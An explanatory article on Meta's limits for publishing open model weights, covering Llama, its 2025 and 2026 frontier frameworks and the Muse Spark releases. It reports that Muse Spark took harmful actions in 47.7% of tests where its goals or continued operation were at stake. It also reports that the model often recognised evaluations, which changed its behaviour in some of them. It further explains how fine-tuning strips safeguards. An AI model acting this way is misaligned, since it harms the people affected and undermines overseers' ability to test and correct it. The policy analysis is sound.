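# "No-go lines": Meta's limits on releasing open model weights

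## What the phrase means, and what Meta said before 2025

A "no-go line" is a level of capability past which Meta says it would not openly release an AI model's weights, the numbers that the model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. Publishing the weights lets anyone download the model, run it and change it. Meta has published the weights of its Llama language models since 2023. In early 2024, Nover's *Why Meta opened up* described Meta as the only established Silicon Valley giant releasing its models this way.

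People attribute the phrase "no-go lines" to Meta representatives, but without a named speaker, date or transcript, so it is safest to read it as a label for a position. Meta set out thresholds for withholding a model in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. By October 2026, when the company published the weights of a model called Muse Spark Open, Meta's Alexandr Wang was saying that it generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The record before 2025 consists mostly of interviews, essays and submissions to governments, which mostly contain assurances rather than limits on release.

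### What releasing weights involves

Access to a model comes in degrees. A developer can keep a model for internal use, let outsiders send it requests through an API while the model stays on the developer's own servers, or publish all of its weights, training data and code. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to govern such releases, defines weights as the numerical parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. "Open weights" means anyone can download those parameters, whatever the licence and whether or not the training data comes with them. Meta usually calls this "open source". As Fortune (2024) pointed out, Llama does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, and its licence bars companies with more than 700 million monthly users unless Meta grants them permission.

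*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that set open-weight models apart, taken from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues: broader access, greater customisability, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, no way to rescind access, and no way to monitor or moderate use. Users want the first three and critics worry about the last two, but the properties are hard to separate because all five follow from users having the model file on their own computers.

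Meta learned early how little control a developer has over model weights once others hold them. It announced the first Llama on February 24, 2023, and offered the weights only to researchers and officials who applied for them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) dates the leak to March 3, a week later, and reports that Meta at first fought to have the copies taken down. Guzman (2023) wrote that by then anyone could download the model, tamper with it and deploy it as they wished. Meta said it would not give up its open research practices, and on July 18 it released Llama 2 with openly downloadable weights.

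Safeguards are also hard to maintain once weights are public. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, but that behavior is encoded in the same weights that the public downloads, so fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can remove it. In its March 2024 response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency gathering views on open models, Meta (2024) acknowledged that a sophisticated and well-resourced developer with the model's code may remove its guardrails, and that the provider cannot issue patches as it would for ordinary software.

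Fine-tuning can also add abilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of someone training an open model on virology publications to make it more useful for biological weapons. The paper also warns that improvements after release can make a model much more capable than its safety tests showed. If a no-go line leaves no margin for such improvements, a model that passes its pre-release tests may cross the line once other people modify it.

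As for monitoring, a company that runs its model behind an API can watch for abuse and close accounts. A company that has published weights has a licence and an acceptable use policy. David Evan Harris, a former research manager for responsible AI at Meta, told Nover that "the threat of lawsuit is the enforcement". In late 2024 the author of Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* asked Meta how it enforces the Llama terms and how often. Meta did not reply, and the author could find no public case of enforcement. (The article is not an attack on open weights as such, and its author allows that the benefits might well outweigh the costs. The complaint is that Meta describes as guardrails things that do not restrain anyone.)

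### The dispute over open release

The argument against release starts from uplift, which is how much a model improves someone's ability to do a harmful task compared with doing it without the model. Where the uplift is large and the harm is severe, the three difficulties above compound. The developer cannot rely on refusals, see the misuse, or take the model back when the misuse comes to light. *Superintelligence Strategy* grants that open weights have clear benefits, including for safety research, but concludes that releasing the weights of a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible. That is a no-go line in the plain sense, though an imprecise one, since a model can help with such a weapon to very different degrees.

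Defenders answer first with marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing tools and models already make possible. Meta asked the NTIA to judge open models this way, comparing them with older technology and with closed models. Its example for the first comparison was phishing. Criminals sent fraudulent emails long before language models existed, and the emails do damage only when a recipient acts on them, such as by giving up a password or installing malicious code. Meta therefore argued that better-written emails need not raise the risk, and that strengthening authentication is a better defense. On the second comparison, Meta argued that thieves can steal closed weights, insiders can leak them, and API filters sometimes fail.

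The method is sound, and a critic of open weights has no good reason to reject it, but the results depend heavily on the case and the baseline. Phishing is a favourable example because writing the email was never the hard part. In a field where attackers are limited by their lack of expertise, the same analysis could reach the opposite conclusion. The comparison with closed models also has a gap, because closed weights might be stolen, while open weights are certain to be public. The baseline also shifts with each release. If each new open model raised an amateur's chance of completing some dangerous task by one percentage point over the best open model before it, each release would seem minor, but ten of them would raise the chance by ten points.

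The defenders' second argument is that outsiders who hold the weights can study a model in ways that an API does not allow. Meta told the NTIA that researchers had tricked an early chatbot, BlenderBot 2, into remembering misinformation, which helped Meta make its successor more resistant. It also said that the open release of its OPT model had enabled University of Maryland research on watermarking machine-written text. These gains go mostly into the next model, however, and copies of the old one already in circulation keep their flaws.

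Meta's case for open models also rested on competition and on who controls the technology. Open models let small firms build products without the cost of training a model, and Meta argued that they set a "floor" which stops any one company from extracting undue rents. It also warned that American restrictions would leave a vacuum for other countries to fill. At the launch of Llama 2, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued against concentrating foundational technology in a handful of corporate giants, as Fortune (2023) reported. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was still making the case in 2026, in stronger terms, saying he was "much more worried" about a small number of labs or people controlling something so capable, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. Meta has a commercial interest in openness, which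 Harris told Nover "gets a lot of people to do free labor for Meta". That interest does not make the argument wrong. Unlike Meta's other arguments, it would also still hold if open models turned out to be dangerous, because it weighs that danger against the danger of concentrated control.

Much of the disagreement is about whether there would be warning before serious misuse. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 essay by a self-described neutral, estimates that the closed frontier is about six months ahead of the best open model, which gives closed developers time to see what is coming. The essay predicts that criminals will do costly but limited damage with open models, and that governments will then step in quickly. If so, nobody needs to fix a line years ahead. The author concedes the strongest counterargument, that bioterrorism attempts are so rare and AI progress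 so fast that a very large attack might come without a small one first. In that case, someone has to draw the line beforehand. Even if smaller incidents do come first, a ban that follows them would not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

### Meta's statements in 2023 and 2024

A stated limit, unlike an assurance, must name a capability or a test result and commit the company to keeping a model's weights private if the model reaches it. Meta's public statements from these two years mostly do neither.

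Nover recounts that Meta's lawyers warned that releasing Llama openly could bring trouble with regulators, but that Zuckerberg sided with Yann LeCun, the scientist who had proposed it. In the summer of 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta about the first Llama, saying the company appeared to have put a powerful tool in the hands of bad actors without much forethought.

Clegg replied to this kind of worry on the BBC on July 19, 2023, the day after the Llama 2 release. He said warnings of existential threats mostly concerned models that did not yet exist, and the ones Meta was releasing were "in many ways" quite stupid. Taylor (2023), in *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually ‘quite stupid’*, also quotes his claim that Meta's models were safer than any others that companies had open-sourced. If open release is acceptable because the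 models are weak, that reason no longer holds once they are strong enough, and Clegg did not say how strong that would be.

Three months later, as the British government prepared for its AI Safety Summit, Meta submitted an account of its safety policies. Under the heading "responsible capability scaling", a term for plans that tie stronger safeguards to stronger capabilities, Meta (2023) described its research teams, its five pillars of responsible AI and its voluntary commitments to the White House, but named no threshold. Elsewhere in the document, Meta wrote that it had tested whether Llama 2 could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". Meta did not say what finding would have stopped the release. The entry on monitoring for misuse after deployment only refers back to the previous answer, which lists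 channels through which users can report problems. The closest Meta came to stating a limit was acknowledging that not every model or technology suits an open-source licence.

That October, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president for AI research, said that Meta was working with industry groups on benchmarks and on guidelines for safe deployment, according to Techyes' *Meta generative ai models open source* (2023), a copy of an article from The Verge.

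In January 2024, Zuckerberg announced that Meta meant to build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly". He did not say what conditions a responsible release would have to meet. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, called the idea irresponsible and "really very scary".

Meta's March 2024 submission to the NTIA is the most informative document of the period. Meta wrote that it is "not dogmatic" about openness and that it had at times chosen not to release tools because it judged their risks too high. For Audiobox, a system that generates speech and sound, it published only a demonstration and a paper, and let a small group of researchers use the model, because such tools can help people impersonate a voice. It also withheld a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. Meta therefore had a record of withholding models before anyone spoke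 of no-go lines. But both were specialised research systems, and the worry it described for Audiobox was impersonation and similar abuse, which is much less severe than mass casualties. The examples give little idea of what a general-purpose language model would have to do for Meta to refuse to release it.

In the same submission, Meta explained that it preferred to decide case by case because "static processes are quickly outdated by the pace of developments". This is a plausible argument against fixed lines, given how fast the field was moving. Yet Meta also urged the NTIA to work with NIST, the US standards institute, on common threat models and evaluations, so that "standard thresholds can be set". It wrote that the results would guide companies on how and whether to release certain models. Meta therefore accepted the idea of thresholds and wanted them to come out of a shared process.

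Meta told the NTIA that a decision to open-source a model should weigh business needs as well as risk, and that publishing a model might not make business sense "at first, or even at all" given the cost of training. If Meta later kept a model closed, that would not by itself show that the company found it dangerous.

Meta's executives continued to promote openness in public. According to TIME, Zuckerberg argued in a July 2024 essay that most concerns about open models were unfounded and that open source would ensure that "power isn’t concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". In December, Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice president, told a Fortune conference that AI would progress in the coming decades only "if we go the open route". Neither the essay nor Paluri's remarks suggested that Meta had ever held a model back.

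Between the NTIA submission and Zuckerberg's essay, Meta took on a more definite obligation. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* notes that proposals to prohibit the release of weights for sufficiently powerful systems were circulating widely by then, some of them aimed at the AI summit in Seoul. The summit produced no ban, but it did produce the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, under which Meta and other developers pledged to define thresholds for intolerable risk. Meta also committed to publishing its framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to Kowatek's *Meta says it may stop development of AI systems*, a copy of a TechCrunch report. For a company that publishes its weights, such a threshold is close to a rule about releasing them, because Meta could not rely on safeguards to bring a model back under the threshold if users could remove them.

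## How Meta's written thresholds work: the 2025 framework and its 2026 revision

Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework on February 3, 2025, to meet the commitment it had made at Seoul. The framework applies only to "frontier" models, which the introduction defines as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones and the glossary defines as models that exceed them. A Meta model that only equalled the best closed systems would therefore be covered under the introduction's definition but not the glossary's.

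### The 2025 framework, step by step

Meta first identified harms, then the model abilities that could lead to them. It listed six catastrophic outcomes, each of which had to meet four criteria. The outcome had to be plausible, meaning that Meta could trace a causal path to it and simulate part of that path. It had to be catastrophic in scale. It had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about with existing tools and resources. The damage also had to be immediate or impossible to remedy.

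Three of the outcomes concern cybersecurity. Cyber 1 is the automated end-to-end compromise of a corporate network that follows best security practice, such as full patching and multi-factor authentication. Cyber 2 is the automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them. Cyber 3 is widespread economic damage from long-form fraud, such as scams in which the fraudster grooms a victim before taking the money.

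The other three concern chemical and biological weapons. CB 1 is the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill. CB 2 is the spread of high-impact biological weapons, comparable to known agents, to highly skilled people. In CB 3, highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

For each outcome, Meta wrote one or more threat scenarios describing how someone could use a model to cause it. In one scenario for CB 1, a small cell with low or moderate skill gains enough scientific and operational ability to carry out complex laboratory work. Meta then named the enabling capabilities a model would need for the scenario, including graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty, and the ability to summarise technical material for non-experts. Meta understandably did not publish the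 detailed steps of its scenarios, since they could serve as instructions, but without them outsiders cannot check how much ability Meta counts as enough.

Testing starts with the enabling capabilities. If an early version of the model performs poorly on them, Meta continues training. If it performs well, Meta evaluates further, possibly with uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with a control group that has only textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Meta then assigns one of three levels:

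- **Moderate:** the model would not give significant uplift towards a threat scenario. The action is "release".
- **High:** the model gives significant uplift but does not enable anyone to execute a whole scenario. The action is "do not release", and only a core research team keeps access.
- **Critical:** the model would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the proposed deployment. The action is "stop development", with access for a small number of experts.

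None of these levels in the 2025 framework applies only to open weights. A high rating rules out external release, whether through a public API or as downloadable weights. The form of release matters during testing. Meta wrote that it would check whether risks stay within the thresholds under the planned release, allowing for the tools and scaffolding (software that helps a model carry out tasks) that an attacker might add. In principle, then, the same model could be rated moderate behind an API and high as a download.

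### How firm the 2025 limits were

The critical level depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which Meta defined to mean that the scenario would not occur without that model. Suppose Meta trains a model that can carry out a Cyber 1 attack, and a rival has already released one that can do the same. The attack could happen without Meta's model, so Meta's model does not uniquely enable it, even though the rival's release did not make Meta's model any less capable. The "net new" criterion has a similar weakness. Once people can bring about an outcome with existing tools, which presumably include other companies' models, the outcome no longer qualifies for the list.

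Meta had urged the NTIA to adopt the same marginal-risk method, which judges a model against what already exists, and there is a reasonable case for it. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a fixed baseline is consistent but could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards. A moving baseline avoids this but may allow gradual escalation, which the report calls "risk creep". When a limit applies only to what a model would "uniquely enable", the least cautious developer with a comparable model determines how strict that limit is.

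A critical rating is also open to revision. Meta reasoned that each scenario covers one essential part of the path to a catastrophe, so other barriers may remain even if a model can execute the scenario. When a model appears to reach the critical level, Meta pauses development, tries to mitigate the risk, and looks for such barriers. If it finds some, it adds them to the framework as new scenarios and reassesses the model, which can then move down to high. The reasoning is sound, since someone who can grow a dangerous agent may still be unable to spread it, but it lets Meta change the threshold after a model has crossed it. The practical effect is limited because a high rating still blocks release and only allows further development.

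It is less clear whether a high risk rating rules out a model's release altogether or only until mitigations work. In section 4.2, Meta wrote that it "will not release the frontier AI externally" if the model is high-risk. But the measure listed for that level in the table of thresholds is to reduce the risk to moderate through mitigations, and moderate-risk models may be released. The second reading is less firm than the words "do not release" suggest, but it fits better with the rest of the document, in which leaders can ask for more mitigations before approving a release and Meta promises to weigh benefits against risks for any model below critical.

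The lenient reading raises a further problem for open weights. Meta's examples of mitigations were fine-tuning, misuse filtering, sanctions screening and geographic blocking, and staged release. Only fine-tuning would stay with a downloaded copy, and users can reverse it.

The 2025 thresholds contain no numbers. Meta stated that the science of evaluation was not robust enough for "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift". That was a fair description of the science, and a made-up number would not have been better. Instead, experts, including external ones where appropriate, would deliberate, and senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment. Without numbers, two careful people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the uplift was "significant", and nothing in the text would settle the disagreement.

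### What changed in 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of the same document. Its change log is dated April 7, 2026, and Meta announced the framework the next day. It may not be the latest version, because Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), published on October 15, cites a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" instead. The new name does not necessarily mean new thresholds, but the ones Meta applied in October may differ from those in the April version.

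| | February 2025 | Version 2, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for high risk | "Significant uplift" towards a threat scenario | Deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario |
| Action at high | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Test for critical risk | Model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Continued development could "substantially contribute", or deployment could "uniquely enable" and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
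| Action at critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations, on conditions |
| Risk domains | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
| "Net new" outcome | Not possible with existing tools and resources | Not possible with existing tools and resources, leaving out general-purpose AI |
| Who decides | An unnamed leadership team | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |

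Meta defines a substantial contribution as being "a material factor" in an outcome. A model can be a material factor without being the only one, so the existence of an equally capable rival no longer exempts Meta's model. The phrase "uniquely enable" remains in one half of the critical test, with the shorter definition of an "essential controlling factor". Meta dropped the sentence about a scenario that would not occur without this particular model. How much a factor must add to be "material" is still a matter of judgement, much as "significant" was.

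The change to "net new" also helps keep the baseline fixed, because the arrival of a capable AI model can no longer remove an outcome from the list. Meta made a similar change to the cyber scenarios. The 2025 scenarios compared the cost of an AI-driven attack with the black-market price of similar services, while those in version 2 compare its cost or speed with what is feasible without frontier AI. But the baseline can still move, because Meta did not change its definition of an uplift study, in which the control group has access to existing AI models. If those models improve, the measured uplift from a new one may shrink.

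Version 2 made some of the cyber outcomes easier to reach. The 2025 version of Cyber 1 required an attack on a network with best-practice protection. Now the network needs only the protection typical of its kind, although the attack must also cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. A model that could break into an ordinary company but not a well-defended one might therefore meet the new scenario without meeting the old one.

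The meaning of "critical" has changed somewhat. A model can now reach that level by contributing substantially to a threat scenario while Meta is still developing it, for example if someone steals the weights or the model acts autonomously inside the company. The table allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which is vague. The accompanying text is stricter and requires completed risk assessments and safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta also concedes there that the security such a model needs is incompatible with continued active development. In practice, that would probably mean a pause, even though the word "stop" no longer appears in the table.

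The new domain, loss of control, covers situations in which humans cannot direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, and cannot feasibly regain that ability. Meta tracks two failures that could lead to loss of control: losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. Meta evaluates a model more closely if it can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. Meta notes that this risk, unlike weapons misuse, is about equally likely under any type of deployment, so keeping the weights private does much less to contain it.

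Version 2 also covers more models. A model now counts as frontier if it is likely to be more capable in a risk domain than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, if it is at least as advanced as a model Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards, or if it is trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Meta can therefore no longer exclude a model just because a competitor has a better one.

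One passage lets either of the two named officers approve a deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The change makes it clearer who is responsible, but both officers are company executives, so the decision is still not independent. Later in 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's board would decide whether new models met safety criteria it had approved, according to reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ*.

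### How version 2 treats open weights

Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), describes the standards as applying to open models, controlled API access and closed models, so the levels still do not single out open weights. However, the tests get harder as the release gets more open.

For internal use, Meta measures the cyber capabilities of the base model. For its own apps and for API access, it adds scaffolding and relevant tools. For an open-weight release, or an API that lets customers fine-tune the model, it also fine-tunes the model to draw out more capability. More generally, when Meta is considering publishing weights, it commits to training the model further in the dangerous domain to try to find the upper limit of what the model could do. This addresses the risk that a model that passes its tests can become more dangerous once other people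 modify it.

Meta tests safeguards in a similar way. For a closed deployment, it assumes attackers who send requests through the API and use the best known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. For open weights, it also considers attackers who can change the model's behaviour by training it further. The main text of the 2025 framework did not mention such attackers.

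These two provisions come closest to a written no-go line for open weights. If a model is high-risk before safeguards, Meta may publish its weights only if the safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower and hold up against people who can retrain the model. Existing refusal training is unlikely to meet that standard. If Meta applied the rule strictly, "deploy with mitigations" would often mean "do not publish the weights" for a high-risk model, though Meta could still offer it through an API.

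The rule's strictness depends on the attacker Meta assumes. The mitigations need only resist attacks that are "realistic" for the deployment and the threat scenario, and Meta does not specify how much data, computing power or skill the attacker has. A months-long effort by a well-funded group is much harder to resist than a few hours of fine-tuning on a rented machine.

### The example numbers

Version 2 includes some numerical criteria, which Meta presents as examples and may revise. Meta uses the main cyber figure to decide whether a model needs further testing. It gives the model simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a single, lightly defended target to find a hidden string of text. The score is pass@10, the probability that the model succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts. If the score is below 75% in every category, Meta rates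 the model's cyber risk as moderate or lower for the outcomes Cyber 1 and Cyber 2.

A model can fail most of its attempts and still reach the pass@10 of 75% that triggers the harder tests. If each attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, then pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>, and a score of 75% corresponds to a *p* of about 13%. A low bar is sensible for a screening test, since an attacker can also try ten times.

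For biological weapons, Meta's example figures concern safeguards. Its criteria for accepting a model's risk include at least 80% refusals or otherwise safe answers on BioTIER, which tests whether a model refuses requests for information that could support the development of such weapons. Under a typical set of adversarial attacks, the minimum falls to 40%, so a model could give unsafe answers to three in five requests and still meet this criterion. Meta may demand more of a more capable model, and the criterion is only one part of the assessment, but 40% is hard to reconcile with the promise of "reliable refusal" elsewhere in the same section. Meta also does not state whether the typical attacks include fine-tuning, which is the most important attack for open weights.

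### A worked example

Take a hypothetical model that scores 80% pass@10 in one category of simple cyber challenges and 50% in all the others. One category above 75% is enough. Under version 2, Meta provisionally rates the model high-risk and cannot go ahead with the deployment in question until it has run harder tests. (One sentence of the procedure, read literally, sends models *below* the threshold to the harder tests, but the surrounding text makes clear that this is a drafting error.)

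The provisional rating applies to a particular form of deployment. Suppose the model reaches 80% only after Meta's testers fine-tune it, and scores 70% with the tools API users would have. Meta must then delay the open release, but this test gives it no reason to hold back the API version.

The harder tests are much closer to real attacks. For Cyber 1, the model must move through a corporate-scale network of several machines. For Cyber 2, it must find and exploit a serious vulnerability in a real, widely used codebase. Meta writes that a high rating depends on "reliable and consistent success", but its example for Cyber 1 is a single challenge completed from end to end without setting off any alarms. The example is scored at pass@10, so a model that succeeds in only one of ten attempts would still be high-risk. If the hypothetical model fails these tests, its rating drops to moderate or lower,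 and the cyber thresholds no longer prevent Meta from publishing the weights.

If it passes them, the high rating stands, and the two versions differ on what happens next. Under version 2, Meta studies whether the capability favours attackers or defenders, considers giving defenders access first, and retests the model with safeguards such as classifiers, rate limits, identity checks and abuse monitoring. It can deploy the model through an API once these reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta followed a similar path with its Muse Wonder model. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta could not rule out high risk in chemistry and biology without safeguards, but rated the remaining risk moderate or lower with them. An open release of the hypothetical model could not rely on rate limits or monitoring, and would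 need safeguards within the weights that survive retraining.

Under the 2025 framework, no score would have triggered anything automatically. Experts would have had to judge whether the model gave significant uplift, and senior staff to agree. If they had rated its risk high, section 4.2, read strictly, would have ruled out both the API and the open release. Read leniently, it would have allowed either once Meta judged that mitigations had lowered the risk to moderate. It would not have explicitly required Meta to test those mitigations against someone retraining the model.

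## The 2026 decisions: Muse Spark kept closed, Muse Spark Open released

Almost six months after Meta published its first framework, Mark Zuckerberg hinted that the company might open fewer of its models. In a July 2025 letter about "personal superintelligence", he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". He did not say which capabilities would require this care. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, noted that Zuckerberg had already said on a podcast in 2024 that it might not be safe to open-source a model after a significant change in AI capabilities.

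Nolan also gave a commercial reason for keeping models closed: rivals can copy and fine-tune published weights. In 2024 Zuckerberg said this mattered less to Meta than to its competitors, because Meta did not depend on selling access to models. That argument had weakened by October 2026, because Meta was then offering developers its own Model API.

### April 2026: Muse Spark launches without open weights

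Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, a year after Llama 4. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as a multimodal reasoning model that can use tools and coordinate several agents. It was available on Meta's website and in its app, and selected users got a private preview of the API. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* calls it the company's first AI model without open weights. That description fits the contrast with Llama, but Meta had earlier withheld specialised systems such as Audiobox.

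Meta published its risk ratings in the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which came out after the model did. The report is dated April 28, but Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, wrote on April 20 that Meta had released a 158-page safety report the week before. Meta probably revised the report after first releasing it.

Meta rated the model high-risk in chemistry and biology before mitigation. The model scored substantially above human experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and Meta found direct evidence of abilities that could help someone acquire, produce or release a harmful agent. Meta then added a system for refusing dangerous requests, measures to deter persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of users' activity, and judged the remaining risk moderate or lower with these safeguards in place. The deployed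 system gave safe answers to 98.0% of the requests in BioTIER, the refusal test for biological weapons, and to 99.4% of the requests in a set about chemical agents.

Meta rated the cybersecurity risk moderate or lower, mainly because the model was not very good at attacks. It succeeded on the first attempt 65.4% of the time on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, compared with 93.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It solved none of the ten scenarios in a harder test called CyScenarioBench.

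Meta also rated the risk of loss of control as moderate or lower. It concluded that the model lacked the abilities needed to undermine safety tests or automated monitoring. But in a test of whether models take harmful actions when their goals or continued operation are at stake, Muse Spark did so 47.7% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 never did. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any other model the group had seen. Meta's follow-up found that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

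These ratings apply to Muse Spark inside Meta's own app. Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed users would not have access to the weights. It also postponed a full assessment of CB 3, the outcome in which highly skilled people develop new biological weapons, until a future deployment called for one. The April report therefore does not establish whether publishing Muse Spark's weights would have been safe.

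### A written threshold or a commercial choice?

The framework alone would probably have kept the weights private, because version 2 lets Meta publish a high-risk model's weights only if the model's safeguards survive retraining. Two of Muse Spark's main safeguards, the measures against persistent misuse and the monitoring of users, work only while Meta runs the model. Meta had not tested whether the model's refusals would survive fine-tuning. Publishing the weights on that evidence would have broken the framework, which Meta had dated the day before.

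But according to the April report, Meta assumed before testing that the weights would not be public, so it skipped the fine-tuning. It did not present the closed launch as the result of a test. If Meta had wanted to publish the weights and found that it could not, there would probably be a record of fine-tuning tests with bad results.

Reporting from before the launch also suggests a business reason. Axios' *Scoop: Meta to open source versions of its next AI models* reported that Alexandr Wang, who led work on the new models, had indicated that some of the largest would stay proprietary. Meta planned to offer open versions of others later, after holding back some pieces and checking that the release would not add new levels of safety risk. Axios interpreted this as a hedge that would keep Meta open enough to attract developers while keeping its biggest models closed where they gave it an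 edge. Alibaba had just done something similar with its strongest Qwen models.

Meta had more to protect than it did in the Llama years. Williams recounts that it had invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI to bring in Wang, and Fortune (2026) reports Meta's claim that Muse Spark matched the older Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute". Releasing the weights would give competitors the finished model and reveal much of its architecture, though not the whole training method.

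According to a secondhand account, Wang told Core Memory in an interview that Muse Spark was "not suitable for open sourcing". Even if that wording is exact, it doesn't establish whether the reasons were safety, commercial or both.

Most likely, Meta had already decided to launch a closed model, and its framework would have required the same thing. The April launch is therefore a poor test of whether the thresholds constrain Meta. A better test would be a model that Meta wanted to release with open weights and that was at least as dangerous before mitigation. Such a model followed within months.

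### August and September: a promise to open a stronger model

Muse Spark became more capable over the summer, and its risk ratings rose. In its July 9 evaluation report for Muse Spark 1.1, Meta (2026) could no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity before mitigation, as well as in chemistry and biology. It again judged the risk moderate or lower with its safeguards in place.

Muse Spark 1.2 followed in August with closed weights and no provision for opening them. Five days later, according to Futurum's *Meta Reopens Its Models*, Meta committed to publishing the weights. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported on August 10 that they would come "in the next few weeks". The model's dangers can hardly have changed in five days, although Meta may have planned the two announcements together.

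Meta did publish one set of weights straight away, for Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters. TechCentral.ie describes it as derived from Muse Spark. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use and modification.

Zuckerberg explained the new direction in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of more than 6,000 words. He calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety and rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. Nick Clegg had made the same case for openness in 2023, and Zuckerberg now applies it to superintelligence. The argument is serious, but it gives no guidance on which models are too dangerous to publish. Someone can accept all of it and still want a limit on releasing a model that would help a small group make a biological weapon.

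Meta also faced competitive pressure. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* points to the rapid improvement of open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Zuckerberg asked American policymakers to lower barriers to data use and to distillation (training one model on another's outputs) so that open American models could compete.

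Meta also said it would give its independent board of directors authority over the safety criteria for future releases. That would involve people who did not build the model, whereas Wang, the Chief AI Officer, is one of the two executives who decide under version 2. But if the directors approve a broad standard such as "acceptable risk" and executives interpret it, the executives would keep most of their discretion. Meta did not mention the board in its October announcement of Muse Spark Open.

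On September 2, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Meta may not have finished its tests, but outsiders could not predict its decision from the published thresholds. They were also still waiting for the weights of 1.2.

### October: Muse Spark Open

Meta released those weights on October 15, nine weeks after the promise, under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.2. The published weights probably differ from those Meta had been running since August, because Meta gave the open model additional safety post-training, which is training done after the main phase in which a model acquires most of its knowledge.

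Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and Meta built it for coding and long tasks. It runs on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. The licence is Meta's own and has "limited commercial terms", so it is more restrictive than Muse Glimmer's.

Meta wrote that it had evaluated the model under its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It also said the results showed strong safeguards. The announcement has no ratings for individual domains, before or after mitigation, and no description of fine-tuning tests. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

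| Model | Weights | Chemical and biological risk | Cybersecurity risk | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (April) | Closed | High before mitigation, moderate or lower after | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (July) | Closed | High before mitigation, moderate or lower after | High before mitigation, moderate or lower after | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark Open (October) | Open | No rating in the announcement | No rating in the announcement | No rating in the announcement |

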